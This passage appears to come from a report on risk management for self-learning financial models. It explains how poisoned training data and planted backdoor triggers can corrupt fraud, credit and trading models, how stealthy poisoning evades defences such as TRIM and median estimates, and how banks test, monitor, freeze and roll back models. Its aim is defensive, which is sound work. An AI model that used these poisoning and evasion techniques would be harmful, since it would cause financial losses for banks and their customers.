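Moderate values can also shift a median. Suppose 21 groups have loss rates spread evenly from 1% to 3%, so the mean and the median are both 2%. An attacker adds five groups with a rate of 2.9%, which is within the normal range. The mean rises to 2.17%, but the median, supposedly the safer estimate, rises further, to 2.25%.

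*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in full models, using data that included the Lending Club loans from the earlier experiment by Jagielski and colleagues. The defences included the Huber method, which counts large errors less heavily than ordinary regression does; TRIM, which repeatedly refits the model to the records with the smallest errors; and SEVER, which deletes records that pull the parameters in an unusual direction. When the attacker gave most weight to staying hidden, most of these defences left the model less accurate than it was with no defence.

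The hidden attacks did less damage than open ones, because records that look normal have less effect on the model. Several of the defences also require the firm to specify how much of the data is poisoned, which it wouldn't know. In an artificial example, TRIM failed once poison exceeded about 24% of the data, even though the researchers had given it the exact number of poisoned records. By then, the poison had shifted the model so much that clean records had larger errors than poisoned ones.

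The researchers' own method, BayesClean, accepts a wider range of records when the data are less consistent, and its advantage appeared mainly when more than 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned. Few attackers could supply that much of a bank's data. Another method, DUTI, uses a small set of trusted records to find the harmful ones, and it worked well on every dataset except house prices. All these tests split the data at random to exclude drift, so they don't show how the defences behave when an attack coincides with a real change in the data.

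### Letting separately trained models vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits how many models a single record can affect. It divides the training data into slices, trains one model on each, and combines the models' votes to make each decision.

Suppose a bank trains 51 models this way, and they vote 36 to 15 to block a payment. If an attacker inserts or removes one record, only the model trained on that slice can change. At worst, it switches its vote, which takes one vote from the majority and adds one to the minority. After ten such changes, the vote is 26 to 25 and the bank still blocks the payment. An eleventh could make it 25 to 26. The number of changes that the decision is certain to survive is

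(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

which is 21 / 2, or 10. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, because it removes one record and inserts another, possibly in a different slice. The decision is therefore safe against any five altered records.

The proof requires that a record's slice depend only on the record itself. If the bank assigned records to slices in turn, one extra record at the start would move all the others to different slices and change every model. The proof also requires that training on the same data always give the same result, so the bank has to fix any random choices in advance.

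The guarantee applies to one decision at a time. Ten records can't change this payment's result, but they may change another where the vote was 27 to 24.

Splitting the data among models lowers accuracy, since each model learns from less of it. Levine and Feizi used 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. The vote was right for 70.16% of test images with 50 models, 55.65% with 250 and 44.52% with 1,000. If the attacker can change only labels, the method loses much less accuracy, because every model can still learn from all the pictures without their labels. With 1,000 models, this version was right for 89.02% of test images, and half of the test images were both correctly classified and safe against 392 changed labels.

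The card bank has more data to divide. With 51 slices, each model would get about 1.8 million payments and 1,800 frauds, enough to learn ordinary patterns. But if customers have reported 100 frauds from a new scam, each model gets only about two of them. The method makes it harder for a few records to influence the model, whether they are poisoned or genuine.

Protection against ten poisoned records would also fail to stop the 250-payment backdoor, which would put about five payments in each slice. The bank could instead assign slices by account number. An attacker with ten accounts could then affect at most ten models, however many payments they made. This seems a better use of the idea in finance, because getting an account is harder than making a payment.

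### Testing a new version before it replaces the old one

A reference set is a fixed, protected set of trusted records that the bank uses to test every new model version. For the fraud model, it might contain 1,000 frauds that investigators have confirmed, along with many honest payments. The bank keeps it out of the training data and has people who don't build the model control it. Confirming the records takes time, but a small set produces imprecise results. If a model catches 20% of frauds, it should catch about 200 of the 1,000, give or take 13. With only 100 frauds, it should catch about 20, give or take four, so the bank could easily miss a real decline.

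An update gate is a test that a new version of the model must pass before it replaces the one in use. The gate might require the new version to catch nearly as many reference frauds as the approved version without blocking more legitimate payments. The gate should also compare the new version with one that a person approved some time ago, not just with last night's, for the same reason that the stability index needs a fixed baseline.

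A backdoor can easily pass these tests. Only two of the bank's 90,000 recent frauds had the rare detail that served as the trigger, so a random choice of 1,000 reference frauds would have only a 2% chance of including either one. A better test is to add each rare detail in turn to copies of the reference frauds and score the copies. The planted detail would lower the score of every copy. With 200 yes-or-no inputs, this takes 200,000 scores, fewer than the bank computes in a day. But this test could miss a trigger that combines several details, and many harmless inputs also lower scores for good reasons.

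Reference sets also favour models that haven't changed. Once criminals have moved from foreign to domestic payments, a model that has correctly adapted will catch fewer of the old foreign frauds. A strict gate would reject it and keep the outdated one. The bank can add a second set of recent records, but an attacker could then poison the test data as well. If the two sets give conflicting results, someone has to find out why.

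Adding tests to a gate increases false alarms. If a gate runs 20 independent tests each night, and each wrongly fails a good version 1% of the time, the gate would reject a good version on about 18% of nights, or 66 times a year. Staff who see this many false alarms may start to approve versions without investigating. An attacker could also deliberately cause rejections, so that the bank keeps using an old model while a new scam spreads.

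### Running a new version without letting it act

In parallel running, a new version of the model scores live payments while the current version makes all the decisions. The bank can compare the two on today's customers without risking money on the new one. If the versions disagree on 400 payments out of a million, investigators can study those 400 instead of looking for problems at random.

The comparison is lopsided, though, because blocked payments never lead to disputes. The bank eventually gets labels for payments that only the new version would block, but it has to contact customers to get labels for those that only the new version would allow. Without those labels, the bank can't tell when the new version would wrongly allow a payment, which is the kind of mistake a backdoor produces.

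The trial is slow because labels arrive late. A two-month trial would give nearly complete labels, but a bank that makes a new version every night would have about 60 versions on trial at once. It could test one version a month instead, but it would lose most of the advantage of nightly retraining.

A silent trial also can't reveal feedback loops. A lending model that doesn't set interest rates can't push anyone into default, and a trading model that places no orders can't move prices. To see these effects, the firm has to let the new version make some real decisions. The card bank could use it for 1% of payments, or 10,000 a day. That limits the loss from an error, but a backdoor could still go unnoticed if the attackers wait until the trial is over to use it.

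### Three causes that look the same

In the earlier label-flipping example, 1,000 false labels among 10,000 large payments to new merchants abroad lowered the recorded fraud rate from 27% to 17%. A fall like this has at least three possible causes:

| Cause | Right response |
|---|---|
| An employee has changed 1,000 labels | Restore the labels and investigate the employee |
| A software fault has lost 1,000 fraud reports | Repair the software, recover the reports and retrain |
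| A new security check has made fraud rarer | Update the model and allow these payments |

If the records are identical in all three cases, no calculation on them can tell the causes apart. If the labels are false and the bank updates its model, it lets through 2,700 frauds every 90 days. If the change is real and the bank refuses to update the model, it blocks 8,300 honest payments to stop 1,700 frauds.

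The bank needs evidence from outside the training data. If the labels are false or the reports are missing, 1,000 of the 8,300 payments marked "legitimate" are frauds, about 12%. By phoning 30 randomly chosen customers from this group, the bank would have a 98% chance of finding at least one fraud. If it finds none, the change is probably real. If it finds some, it should be able to tell from the log of label changes whether an employee or a software fault was responsible.

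Calling customers works less well when the attackers own the accounts, and not at all when the outcome hasn't happened yet. In a credit-scoring example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a new lender checks everyone's credit record for marketing purposes, which adds an enquiry to each record. A model that treats recent enquiries as a sign of risk then gives everyone a worse score, although nobody has become riskier. The stability index can't distinguish this from a real increase in people looking for credit, so the lender using the model has to ask the credit bureau what changed.

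Attackers can make the problem harder. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes how they can add records that contradict a real change while it is happening, or imitate a new pattern to waste labelling effort. Suppose investigators can check 200 unusual payments a day, and a new scam produces 40. If attackers add 1,000 unusual but legitimate payments, a random sample of 200 would include only about eight from the scam.

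An attack is sometimes detectable because it depends on the model. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out that most methods for detecting drift assume that the change is unrelated to the model in use. But if many new payments score 18% or 19%, just below the bank's 20% threshold, someone may be adjusting them to get through. The bank could lower the threshold to 15% for a random part of its payments and see whether the cluster moves to just below 15%, since ordinary shoppers would have no reason to follow the threshold. This test can reveal that someone is adapting to the model, but not whether they also want to corrupt its training data.

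### Should a firm discard unusual data?

Discarding unusual data makes sense only if harmful records look unusual, most unusual records are harmful, and the firm loses little by deleting the harmless ones.

Software faults and crude attacks often produce harmful records that look unusual, such as an amount 100 times too large. But the attacks by Koh and colleagues kept their records within the accepted range, and the 250 backdoor payments were ordinary purchases.

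Harmful records are so rare that most unusual records are usually harmless. Suppose a filter catches all 250 backdoor payments and wrongly flags 1% of the bank's other 90 million records. It flags about 900,000 records, and only one in 3,600 of them is part of the attack.

Deleting unusual records can be expensive when a new kind of fraud appears. Suppose a scam produces 40 frauds a day, each for $500, and they differ more from the average fraud than any others in the data. Customers report them all promptly, so the bank collects 3,600 correctly labelled examples over 90 days. But a filter that deletes the most unusual 5% of about 90,000 frauds removes roughly 4,500 records, including all 3,600 examples of the scam. The model would never learn to detect the scam, however long it lasted, and the bank would lose $20,000 a day.

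A bank is justified in deleting impossible records, such as a payment dated next year. If records are merely unusual, it would do better to have someone examine a sample, or to reduce their influence without removing them, because some of the most valuable records in fraud detection are also the strangest.

### Holding data until the labels arrive

A quarantine keeps new records out of training for a fixed time. If the card bank waits two months, customers will have reported 95% of the missed frauds before the model trains on them. The delay would have weakened the attack that Paladini and colleagues simulated, because the attack depended on missed frauds entering the training data as legitimate payments.

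A quarantine also forces an attacker to start earlier. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) proposes measuring an attack by how early it begins and how long it lasts, not by its number of records. Attackers may be able to add more records easily, but they can't add them in the past. With a two-month quarantine, records added in the two months before a training run can't affect the resulting model. A patient group can still wait out the quarantine, because the 250 backdoor payments would still be legitimate after two months and would be released with the correct labels.

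But the scam that costs $20,000 a day would cost $1.2 million before its first record left quarantine. The backdoor gang in the earlier example stole $20,000 in total, and the quarantine would only have delayed them. Holding back all of a fraud model's new data for that long seems unwise unless the bank has another way to respond to new scams.

If the bank released confirmed frauds for training immediately but held back payments with no complaint yet, it would distort the fraud rate in the training data. Suppose 1,000 payments of a new kind arrive in a week, 20 of them are fraudulent, and customers report five. If only those five enter the training data, every example of this kind is a fraud, and the model would learn to block the 980 honest payments too. People could also exploit the faster route by falsely disputing payments to a rival merchant. It is safer for investigators to use the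 early reports to write a temporary rule, which they can withdraw once the other labels arrive.

Holding new data for a day before training on it does little harm to a model that forecasts prices ten seconds ahead, as long as markets are behaving normally. The delay gives the exchange time to cancel mistaken trades and news services time to correct false headlines. Labels for a credit model already take a year or more to arrive, so a longer quarantine would help little. It also wouldn't correct labels that are misleading when they arrive, such as those of borrowers whose payment holidays hid their defaults.

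## Assessing the risk before and during use

Screening and update gates cost money and can slow a model's learning, so a firm has to decide which of its models need them most. To decide, it assesses each model's risk before use and again when the model, its data or its purpose changes.

### Five questions about one model

Suppose a European bank uses a self-learning model to block fraudulent transfers. A script retrains the model and puts the new version into use every night. The bank's assessment might start like this:

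| Question | Answer for the transfer model |
|---|---|
| Who can influence its data? | Customers, who make transfers and report fraud; 40 investigators, who can change labels; a vendor that supplies a risk score for each phone |
| What can it do without approval? | Block or release transfers of up to €50,000; new versions also go into use without approval |
| How much could an error affect? | Two million customers and €1 million of attempted fraud a day |
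| How soon would an error show? | Customers report a quarter of missed frauds within a week and 70% within a month |
| Which other models share its data? | The account-opening model trains on the same fraud labels, and the login check uses the same phone scores |

Specific answers are more useful than ratings of "high" or "medium". If the bank finds that one investigator can relabel 200 cases a day without a second signature, it knows what to fix. The last row shows that a false label could damage two models at once. It also shows that the login check is a poor backup for the transfer model, because an error in the vendor's phone scores would distort the results of both.

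OSFI lists similar factors for rating a model, including the size and growth of the portfolio, the model's autonomy, the reliability of its inputs and its effect on customers. The US banking agencies separate inherent risk from materiality in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Inherent risk rises with a model's complexity and the number of assumptions behind it, while materiality depends on how much business relies on the model and for what purpose.

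Neither list includes how soon the firm would notice an error. OSFI wants the rating to reflect the risk before any controls, so that a firm can't give a dangerous model a low rating because it trusts its own monitoring. But loan outcomes take a year or more to arrive however carefully a lender monitors them, so that delay belongs in the rating even under OSFI's approach.

### What a failure would cost

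Suppose the transfer model normally stops 88% of attempted fraud by value, and a fault or an attack lowers this to 47%. These figures are only illustrative. They come from the insurance-claims experiment by Kure and colleagues, whose published results are inconsistent with each other.

extra loss = attempted fraud per day × fall in recall × days until the bank fixes the problem

With €1 million of attempted fraud a day, the extra loss is €1 million × 0.41, or €410,000 a day. The total is €12.3 million if the bank takes 30 days to find and fix the problem, and €1.23 million if it takes three.

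The real figure could be higher if criminals notice that more transfers are getting through. If they double their attempts after ten days, the extra loss over 30 days rises to €22.9 million. A bank that fixed the problem on the third day would also avoid this increase.

To get an expected yearly loss, the bank would multiply the loss from a failure by the probability of such a failure in a year. If the failure lasts 30 days, a probability of 1% gives €123,000 and a probability of 10% gives €1.23 million. Nobody can estimate this probability well, since there is no public record of how often such failures happen. The bank's own history doesn't help much, because even if the true probability were 45% a year, the bank would have a 5% chance of going five years without a failure. It may also have had failures that it never noticed.

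Finding the problem in three days instead of 30 cuts the expected loss by 90%, whatever the probability of the problem. The bank can test the time to detection, unlike the probability. It can corrupt the labels in a copy of last year's data, replay the year with that copy, and count the days until its monitoring raises an alarm.

Three days is a realistic time to notice a failure this large. If the average attempted fraud is €1,000, the model normally misses 120 a day, and the bank receives about as many fraud reports. After the failure, the model misses 530 a day. If customers report a quarter of the additional 410 evenly over the first week, the bank gets about 15 extra reports on the first day, 29 on the second and 44 on the third. A rise from 120 to 164 is about four times the usual random variation, so someone who checks the daily count should notice it. Weekends and holidays also affect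 the count, which might delay detection by a few days. But if the bank waits two months for nearly complete labels before it calculates recall, it loses about €24.6 million.

Small failures can last much longer. A narrow backdoor that lets through five extra frauds a day would be almost invisible among 120 reports. At €5,000 a day, it would cost €600,000 over 120 days. Similarly, suppose a lender's credit model wrongly approves €500,000 of loans a day, and the lender eventually loses an extra 5% of that money. That is only €25,000 a day, but if the lender takes a year to notice, it has already committed itself to losing €9.1 million. The assessment therefore needs to cover several kinds of failure, including slow ones.

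### What supervisors ask for

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7, the model-risk guidance that large American banks had followed since 2011. The new guidance mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets and contains no enforceable standards. Examiners will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

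SR 26-2 covers non-generative AI, such as the transfer model, but excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. The OCC said in its bulletin on the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". No such request appears in the OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), a list that runs to 13 November. The FDIC has issued its own request, but it concerns IT examinations, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

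On 4 November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for "Super Intelligence", the US government's new name for AI. It applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validating a system at a single point in time may not be enough if updates change its behaviour. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* reports that the OCC also names data poisoning as a threat. Both concerns apply equally to the transfer model, but that model falls mainly under SR 26-2. For a model that changes every night, SR 26-2 offers little beyond the principle that the timing of validation depends on how often and how much a model changes.

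The OCC's framework creates no new requirements. It mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026). But examiners were already asking about AI before the framework appeared. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that they wanted to know about vendors, "kill switches" and plans for failures. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, now have their own questions and risk tiers.

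Canada addresses self-learning models more directly. Guideline E-23 takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to insurers as well as banks. OSFI lists changes to a model's parameters among the events that should prompt a review, and expects approval before a change goes into use. Read literally, this would mean reviewing the transfer model every night. When firms asked how they could approve models that are always changing, OSFI replied that they should set their own internal criteria for when a self-learning model has materially changed.

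The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its five principles cover identifying and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and limiting the harm from a model's weaknesses. Banks rank models by materiality and complexity, so a self-learning model that makes important decisions should receive more scrutiny than a simple one with a minor role.

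The EU's AI Act will make some duties legally binding from 2 December 2027, a date the EU has pushed back. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. It also requires measures against data poisoning "where appropriate". High-risk systems include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance, but the Act exempts fraud detection from the credit category. A self-learning credit model would come under Article 15, but the transfer model probably would not.

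Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued AI guidelines for all financial institutions on 7 October 2026. Firms should meet the first part by October 2027 and the rest by October 2028, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. The expected controls include monitoring and change management, which matter most for a model that keeps changing. Firms should also consider how much autonomy a system has and what would happen if it performed poorly, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*.

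The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, published 12 sound practices a week later. Firms should assess an AI system's risks "at inception and thereafter", according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). The June consultation version was non-binding, and Mondaq's *The FSB’s Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption* describes it as a summary of what leading institutions already do.

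### When do small updates add up to a new model?

Suppose the parameter for "abroad" in the three-input card-fraud model falls by 0.02 a night, from 2.5 to 1.7 over 40 nights. No single update looks important, but the bank ends up with a model that no longer blocks the same payments as the one it approved. There is no natural point at which the old model becomes a new one, so the bank has to decide how much change should trigger a new review. It can measure the change in the model's parameters, outputs or performance, compared with the last version a person approved.

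With a limit of 0.5 on the change in any parameter, the bank would stop the updates on night 25. That would be too late, because the score for a large payment to a new merchant abroad falls below the 20% blocking threshold on night 20, and this is the only kind of payment that such a simple model blocks. A limit of 0.3 would stop the updates on night 15, before any decision had changed. To choose the right limit, the bank needs to look at how close the scores are to the threshold as well as at the parameters.

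Parameters can also change without affecting the model's output. Suppose every foreign payment is in a foreign currency and every domestic payment is in the local one. A model could then give a weight of 2.5 to "abroad" and zero to "foreign currency", or 1.25 to each, and produce identical scores. A neural network has a huge number of equivalent versions, so a limit on parameters makes sense only for simple models.

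An output test avoids this problem by counting the decisions on which the approved and new versions differ, as in parallel running. It doesn't need labels, so the bank can finish it before the new version goes into use. However, the overall count can be misleading. After 40 nights, the two versions of the card model disagree on only about 110 of a million payments, or 0.011%. But those 110 are the only payments the approved version would have blocked, and the new version blocks none. The bank needs a separate limit for blocked payments, such as requiring the new version to block at least 95% of those that the approved one would.

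The output test can't show whether a change is an improvement. If foreign payments really have become safer, the bank should stop blocking many of them. A performance test can show whether the change is an improvement, but only after enough labels arrive. Overall performance can also stay the same even when the model's decisions change a lot. Two versions may each catch 880 of the same 1,000 frauds but miss a completely different 120, so they disagree on 240 frauds. A lender could keep the same default rate while its model begins to refuse a different group of people. Performance can also fall without any change in the model, because criminals change their methods.

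The output test is therefore better for deciding each night whether a new version can go into use, and the performance test is better for deciding later whether the approved version is still good enough. Neither test stops gradual drift if reviewers keep approving small changes, so the bank also needs to keep the original version as a fixed baseline. For example, if each of ten successive approved versions blocks 96% of the payments that its predecessor blocked, the tenth may block only about two thirds of the payments that the original did.

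Under the AI Act, a developer can describe in advance how a high-risk system may change as it learns. Changes within that description don't count as a "substantial modification", which could require a new assessment of whether the system complies with the Act. This amounts to approving a range of models instead of a single version. It suits a model that updates every night, but the developer has to choose the range before knowing how customers or markets will change. If the range is too wide, almost any change could avoid a new assessment.

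An agent with a memory needs a different version of the output test. Its stored notes can change what it does, and so can new tools or prompts, according to an FSB warning reported by PYMNTS. A bank could give the agent the same 100 tasks every week, but the agent may respond differently even when nothing has changed, so the bank would have to repeat each task several times to learn how much variation is normal.

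### The same mistake at many firms

Suppose each of ten banks has a 5% chance of a serious model failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more banks fail in the same year is about 1 in 16,000. If all ten use the same vendor's model and every failure comes from a fault in that model, that chance rises to 5%. Each bank's own risk is the same in both cases, so its assessment could be identical.

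In April 2025, the Bank of England warned that if many firms relied on the same open-source components or data libraries, an unknown error could lead them all to misprice credit. The eventual losses could make them lend less, or damage confidence in other firms. The Bank compared this with the 2008 financial crisis, when the collective mispricing of risk helped to fuel a debt bubble. The crisis shows that shared errors can be dangerous, but it is not evidence that AI models will produce one on the same scale.

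Shared models could lead firms to hold similar positions and sell them at the same time. Suppose ten funds use models that sell some of their bonds whenever the price falls by 1%. One fund's sales lower the price by 0.15%, which the market can absorb, but if all ten sell together, the price falls by 1.5% and triggers another round of selling. This can happen even if no fund's model contains an error, because each fund considers its own losses and not the effect of everyone selling together.

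AI could also make firms less alike. The Bank of England notes that investment managers could offer clients more customised portfolios, which might make those portfolios less correlated. Better risk management could also mean that fewer firms have to sell in a crisis. Whether AI increases or reduces correlated errors depends on how many firms use the same models and data, which outsiders cannot easily see.

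Poisoning a vendor's training data could also be more profitable than poisoning one bank's. The vendor's data would probably contain more frauds with the chosen trigger, so attackers might need more payments to plant the backdoor. But once the backdoor worked, they could use it at every bank that relied on the vendor's model.

A bank may still be right to choose the shared model. Suppose a model trained on ten banks' data has a 5% chance of failing in a year, while each bank's own model would have an 8% chance. The shared model is safer for each bank but more dangerous for the group, because a failure would hit all ten at once. A bank has little reason to pay for a less reliable model to make the system more diverse.

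Banks can reduce the danger by checking a vendor's updates before using them. Some firms asked OSFI for a grace period to validate updates after deployment, since they may have little control over when the vendor makes changes. OSFI did not provide one, although a firm may allow exceptions for limited and specific uses. Checking updates before use gives a bank time to find a fault, but banks that run similar tests may all miss the same one.

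Under US guidance, each bank should consider whether its own models share data, assumptions or methods. A bank can check this using its inventory of models and their data sources, but it can't see its competitors' inventories. A supervisor could combine the inventories and find, for example, that eight of ten banks buy phone scores from the same vendor. The Bank of England has suggested that it might track such risks using AI incident reports and exercises involving many firms. It also has powers over outside suppliers that become critical to the financial system, and has said that these could include some providers of data and AI models.

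In September 2026, US agencies proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on vendors with a less prescriptive version because banks had often applied it too broadly, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*. The proposal would let a bank match its checks to the risk of each relationship and accept some remaining risk. This is reasonable for one bank that rents a low-risk tool, but if every bank accepts the same small risk from the same vendor, the combined risk may be large.

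### Principles or specific requirements?

One argument for principles over detailed rules is that models differ so much. A limit of 0.3 on parameter changes might suit the card model but be meaningless for a neural network. A two-month wait for labels might be sensible for one fraud model but useless for a trading model. Detailed rules can also go out of date quickly. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, notes that US regulators consider definitive guidance on generative and agentic AI impractical because the technology changes so fast, but argues that banks still have to face the risks.

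Uniform rules could cause banks to make errors at the same time. If every bank had to suspend its fraud model when recall fell by ten percentage points, a new scam could make them all switch to simpler detection rules on the same day, and criminals would then know which defences they faced.

The case for specific requirements is that firms have an incentive to be lenient with themselves. Reviews cost money, and a firm that chooses its own test for material change can set the limit so high that it never has to do a review. Examiners would also struggle to compare a bank that measures parameters with one that measures recall. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that SR 26-2 leaves bankers to sort out many questions about AI themselves. MAS says respondents to its consultation strongly supported a principles-based approach, but this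 is weak evidence that the approach works, because firms that would have to follow detailed rules have an obvious reason to prefer principles.

A requirement can also be legally binding without being specific. Article 15 of the AI Act will be law, but its phrase "as far as possible" leaves a lot of room for argument. SR 26-2 is neither binding nor specific, so a bank that sets no limit on how far its model may change does not breach it.

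Supervisors could specify the test and let each firm choose the limit. For example, they could require every bank to corrupt 1% of the fraud labels in a copy of its data and report how many days its monitoring took to detect the errors. A bank that took 40 days would have to explain why, whatever kind of model it used. Supervisors could also use the results to compare banks. Banks might tune their monitoring to detect the standard test and miss other failures, so supervisors would have to vary the corruption from year to year.

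## Contingency planning: stopping, replacing and restoring a model

A contingency plan sets out who can stop a faulty model, what replaces it, and how the firm returns to a model it trusts. OSFI expects firms to have such plans for models that deteriorate, fail or become unavailable. A bank usually has to act on its plan before it knows whether the cause is an attack, a software fault or a real change in fraud.

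### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose the card bank uses a fuller version of its fraud model, which blocks 500 payments a day, 200 of them fraudulent. The 500 include 200 online marketplace purchases that the model scores at 30%. Customers confirm by text that 60 of these are frauds. A software update then stops the customers' replies from reaching the training database, so the database records those 60 frauds a day as "legitimate".

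The bank trains on the last 90 days, so after t days the score for these purchases falls to

30% × (1 − t/90)

The score is 25% on day 15, reaches the 20% blocking threshold on day 30 and is down to 15% on day 45. The bank's decisions don't change for the first month, but from day 30 it lets these purchases through and loses an extra $30,000 a day, at $500 per fraud. On day 45, after the bank has lost an extra $450,000, a monthly test shows that the model catches only 140 of the 1,000 reference frauds, down from 200.

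| Time | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The test result sets off an alarm | Automatic |
| 09:10 | The bank cancels that night's retraining and stops deleting old versions and data | The analyst on duty |
| 10:30 | A version saved 30 days ago replaces the latest one | The heads of fraud and model risk |
| 14:00 | Staff compare fraud cases with training labels and find about 2,000 confirmed frauds labelled "legitimate", the first from 45 days ago | The investigation team |
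| 18:00 | Engineers repair the software and correct the labels | The head of data |
| Tuesday 02:00 | Retraining from scratch produces a new version | The model's developers |
| Tuesday to Friday | The new version runs in parallel, then decides 10% of payments | Independent reviewers |
| Next Monday | The new version takes over and nightly learning resumes | Both department heads and the reviewers |

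At 09:10, the bank could easily forget to stop the deletions. If it cancelled only the retraining, a clean-up script would keep deleting the oldest saved version every night, even though this is when the bank would most need old versions.

### Freezing the model or switching it off

Freezing the model stops its parameters from changing, but the bank still acts on its scores until it switches the model off.

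Freezing is the right response when the bank distrusts its new data but the version in use still works, for example when a wave of suspicious disputes arrives. A freeze of one night does almost no harm, but during a long freeze the model can't learn about new scams, so investigators have to write temporary rules for them.

Freezing a model can't repair parameters that bad data has already changed. It also doesn't protect against false input at decision time, such as a foreign merchant that appears to be domestic. If an agent has a memory, the bank has to stop it from reading suspect notes as well as from writing new ones.

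The bank should switch a model off when it does worse than whatever would replace it. The faulty version on day 45 still stopped 140 frauds a day, so switching it off with no replacement would have cost another $70,000 a day. Yesterday's losses are a reasonable guide to today's when the cause is a software fault, but not during an attack, because a gang with a working backdoor could make a thousand fraudulent payments in an hour. If an attack seems plausible, the bank could keep the model running and cap the total amount that customers can send to any new merchant.

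Trading programs can lose money in seconds, so the case for stopping them first and investigating later is stronger. But stopping them can leave the firm exposed. Suppose a dealer holds $50 million of shares and uses a program to hedge them, which means taking opposite positions that gain when the shares fall. If the shares typically move by 1% a day, an hour without hedging exposes the dealer to a typical gain or loss of about $200,000, so someone has to be ready to hedge by hand.

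The analyst on duty should be able to freeze learning without anyone else's approval, since a freeze does little harm and is easy to reverse. Replacing the model affects customers immediately, so it makes sense to require approval from two senior people, but to let the analyst act if neither answers within 30 minutes. Restarting should need more approval than stopping, including from someone who didn't build the model. The bank should choose its triggers in advance. For example, it could freeze learning if the model catches fewer than 170 reference frauds, and decide on a replacement within two hours if it catches fewer than 150.

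### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost control of a program that sent share orders to exchanges. A software installation mistake caused the problem, not a learning failure, but Knight faced the same decisions about stopping and reversing. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

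Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched this function on. The old function was supposed to stop sending orders once a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted completed shares and hadn't retested the function. When customers' orders arrived with the setting on, the eighth server sent orders without stopping.

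The program made 4 million trades from 212 small customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but nothing stopped the orders when the account exceeded it. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed the limit in under a second.

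Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff looked for the cause while the program kept trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This made the problem worse because those servers then began to run the old function too.

A bank could be wrong to assume that restoring an old fraud model is safe if a supplier has since changed the format of an input. Before letting the old version make decisions, the bank should run it on a sample of today's payments, which takes minutes.

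### What takes over?

Suppose each honest payment that the card bank blocks costs it $20 in lost fees and customer calls. On the Monday of the incident, it could compare these options:

| Option | Frauds stopped per day | Honest payments blocked per day | Net saving per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the latest version | 140 | 160 | $66,800 |
| Use the version saved 30 days ago | 200 | 300 | $94,000 |
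| Use one simple rule: block large payments to new merchants abroad | 30 | 80 | $13,400 |
| Keep the latest version and refuse all marketplace purchases | 240 | 50,060 | −$881,200 |

The last row assumes 50,000 marketplace purchases a day, 100 of them fraudulent. Suspending a service stops all of its fraud, but suspending everyday payments usually costs far more than the fraud does. Suspension is more reasonable for new loans, because most applicants can wait a few days.

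At 10:30 the bank doesn't yet know when the corruption began, so the older version, although it looks best, may have learned from the same bad data. Passing the reference test doesn't rule out a backdoor. Keeping a retired model trained a year ago would give the bank a more independent fallback, although it would miss recent scams. OSFI expects firms to keep retired models for a set period as a benchmark or fallback.

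Simple rules can handle any number of payments and don't learn from labels, so bad labels can't change them. But they use the same inputs as the model, so if a thief makes a foreign merchant look domestic, the rule in the table fails too. Criminals can also work out a simple rule by trial and error, so it becomes less useful the longer it stays in place.

Human review has the opposite problem. In an earlier example, the bank's investigators could check 200 payments a day. The 200 marketplace purchases that the faulty model now misses each day would take all their time. If the bank sent them all 500 payments a day that a working model would block, 1,500 would be waiting after five days, which is more than a week's work. Customers' payments would be on hold until they were checked.

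Investigators can repeat the model's errors too. They may approve a payment because they see a score of 15% beside it, so the bank should hide the scores of a model it no longer trusts. Their screen may also show a false merchant country from the same data feed the model uses.

### When no clean version survives

Rollback means returning to an earlier saved version of a model and its data. The card bank keeps each nightly version for 30 days, but the corruption began 45 days before anyone discovered it, so every remaining version was trained on bad labels.

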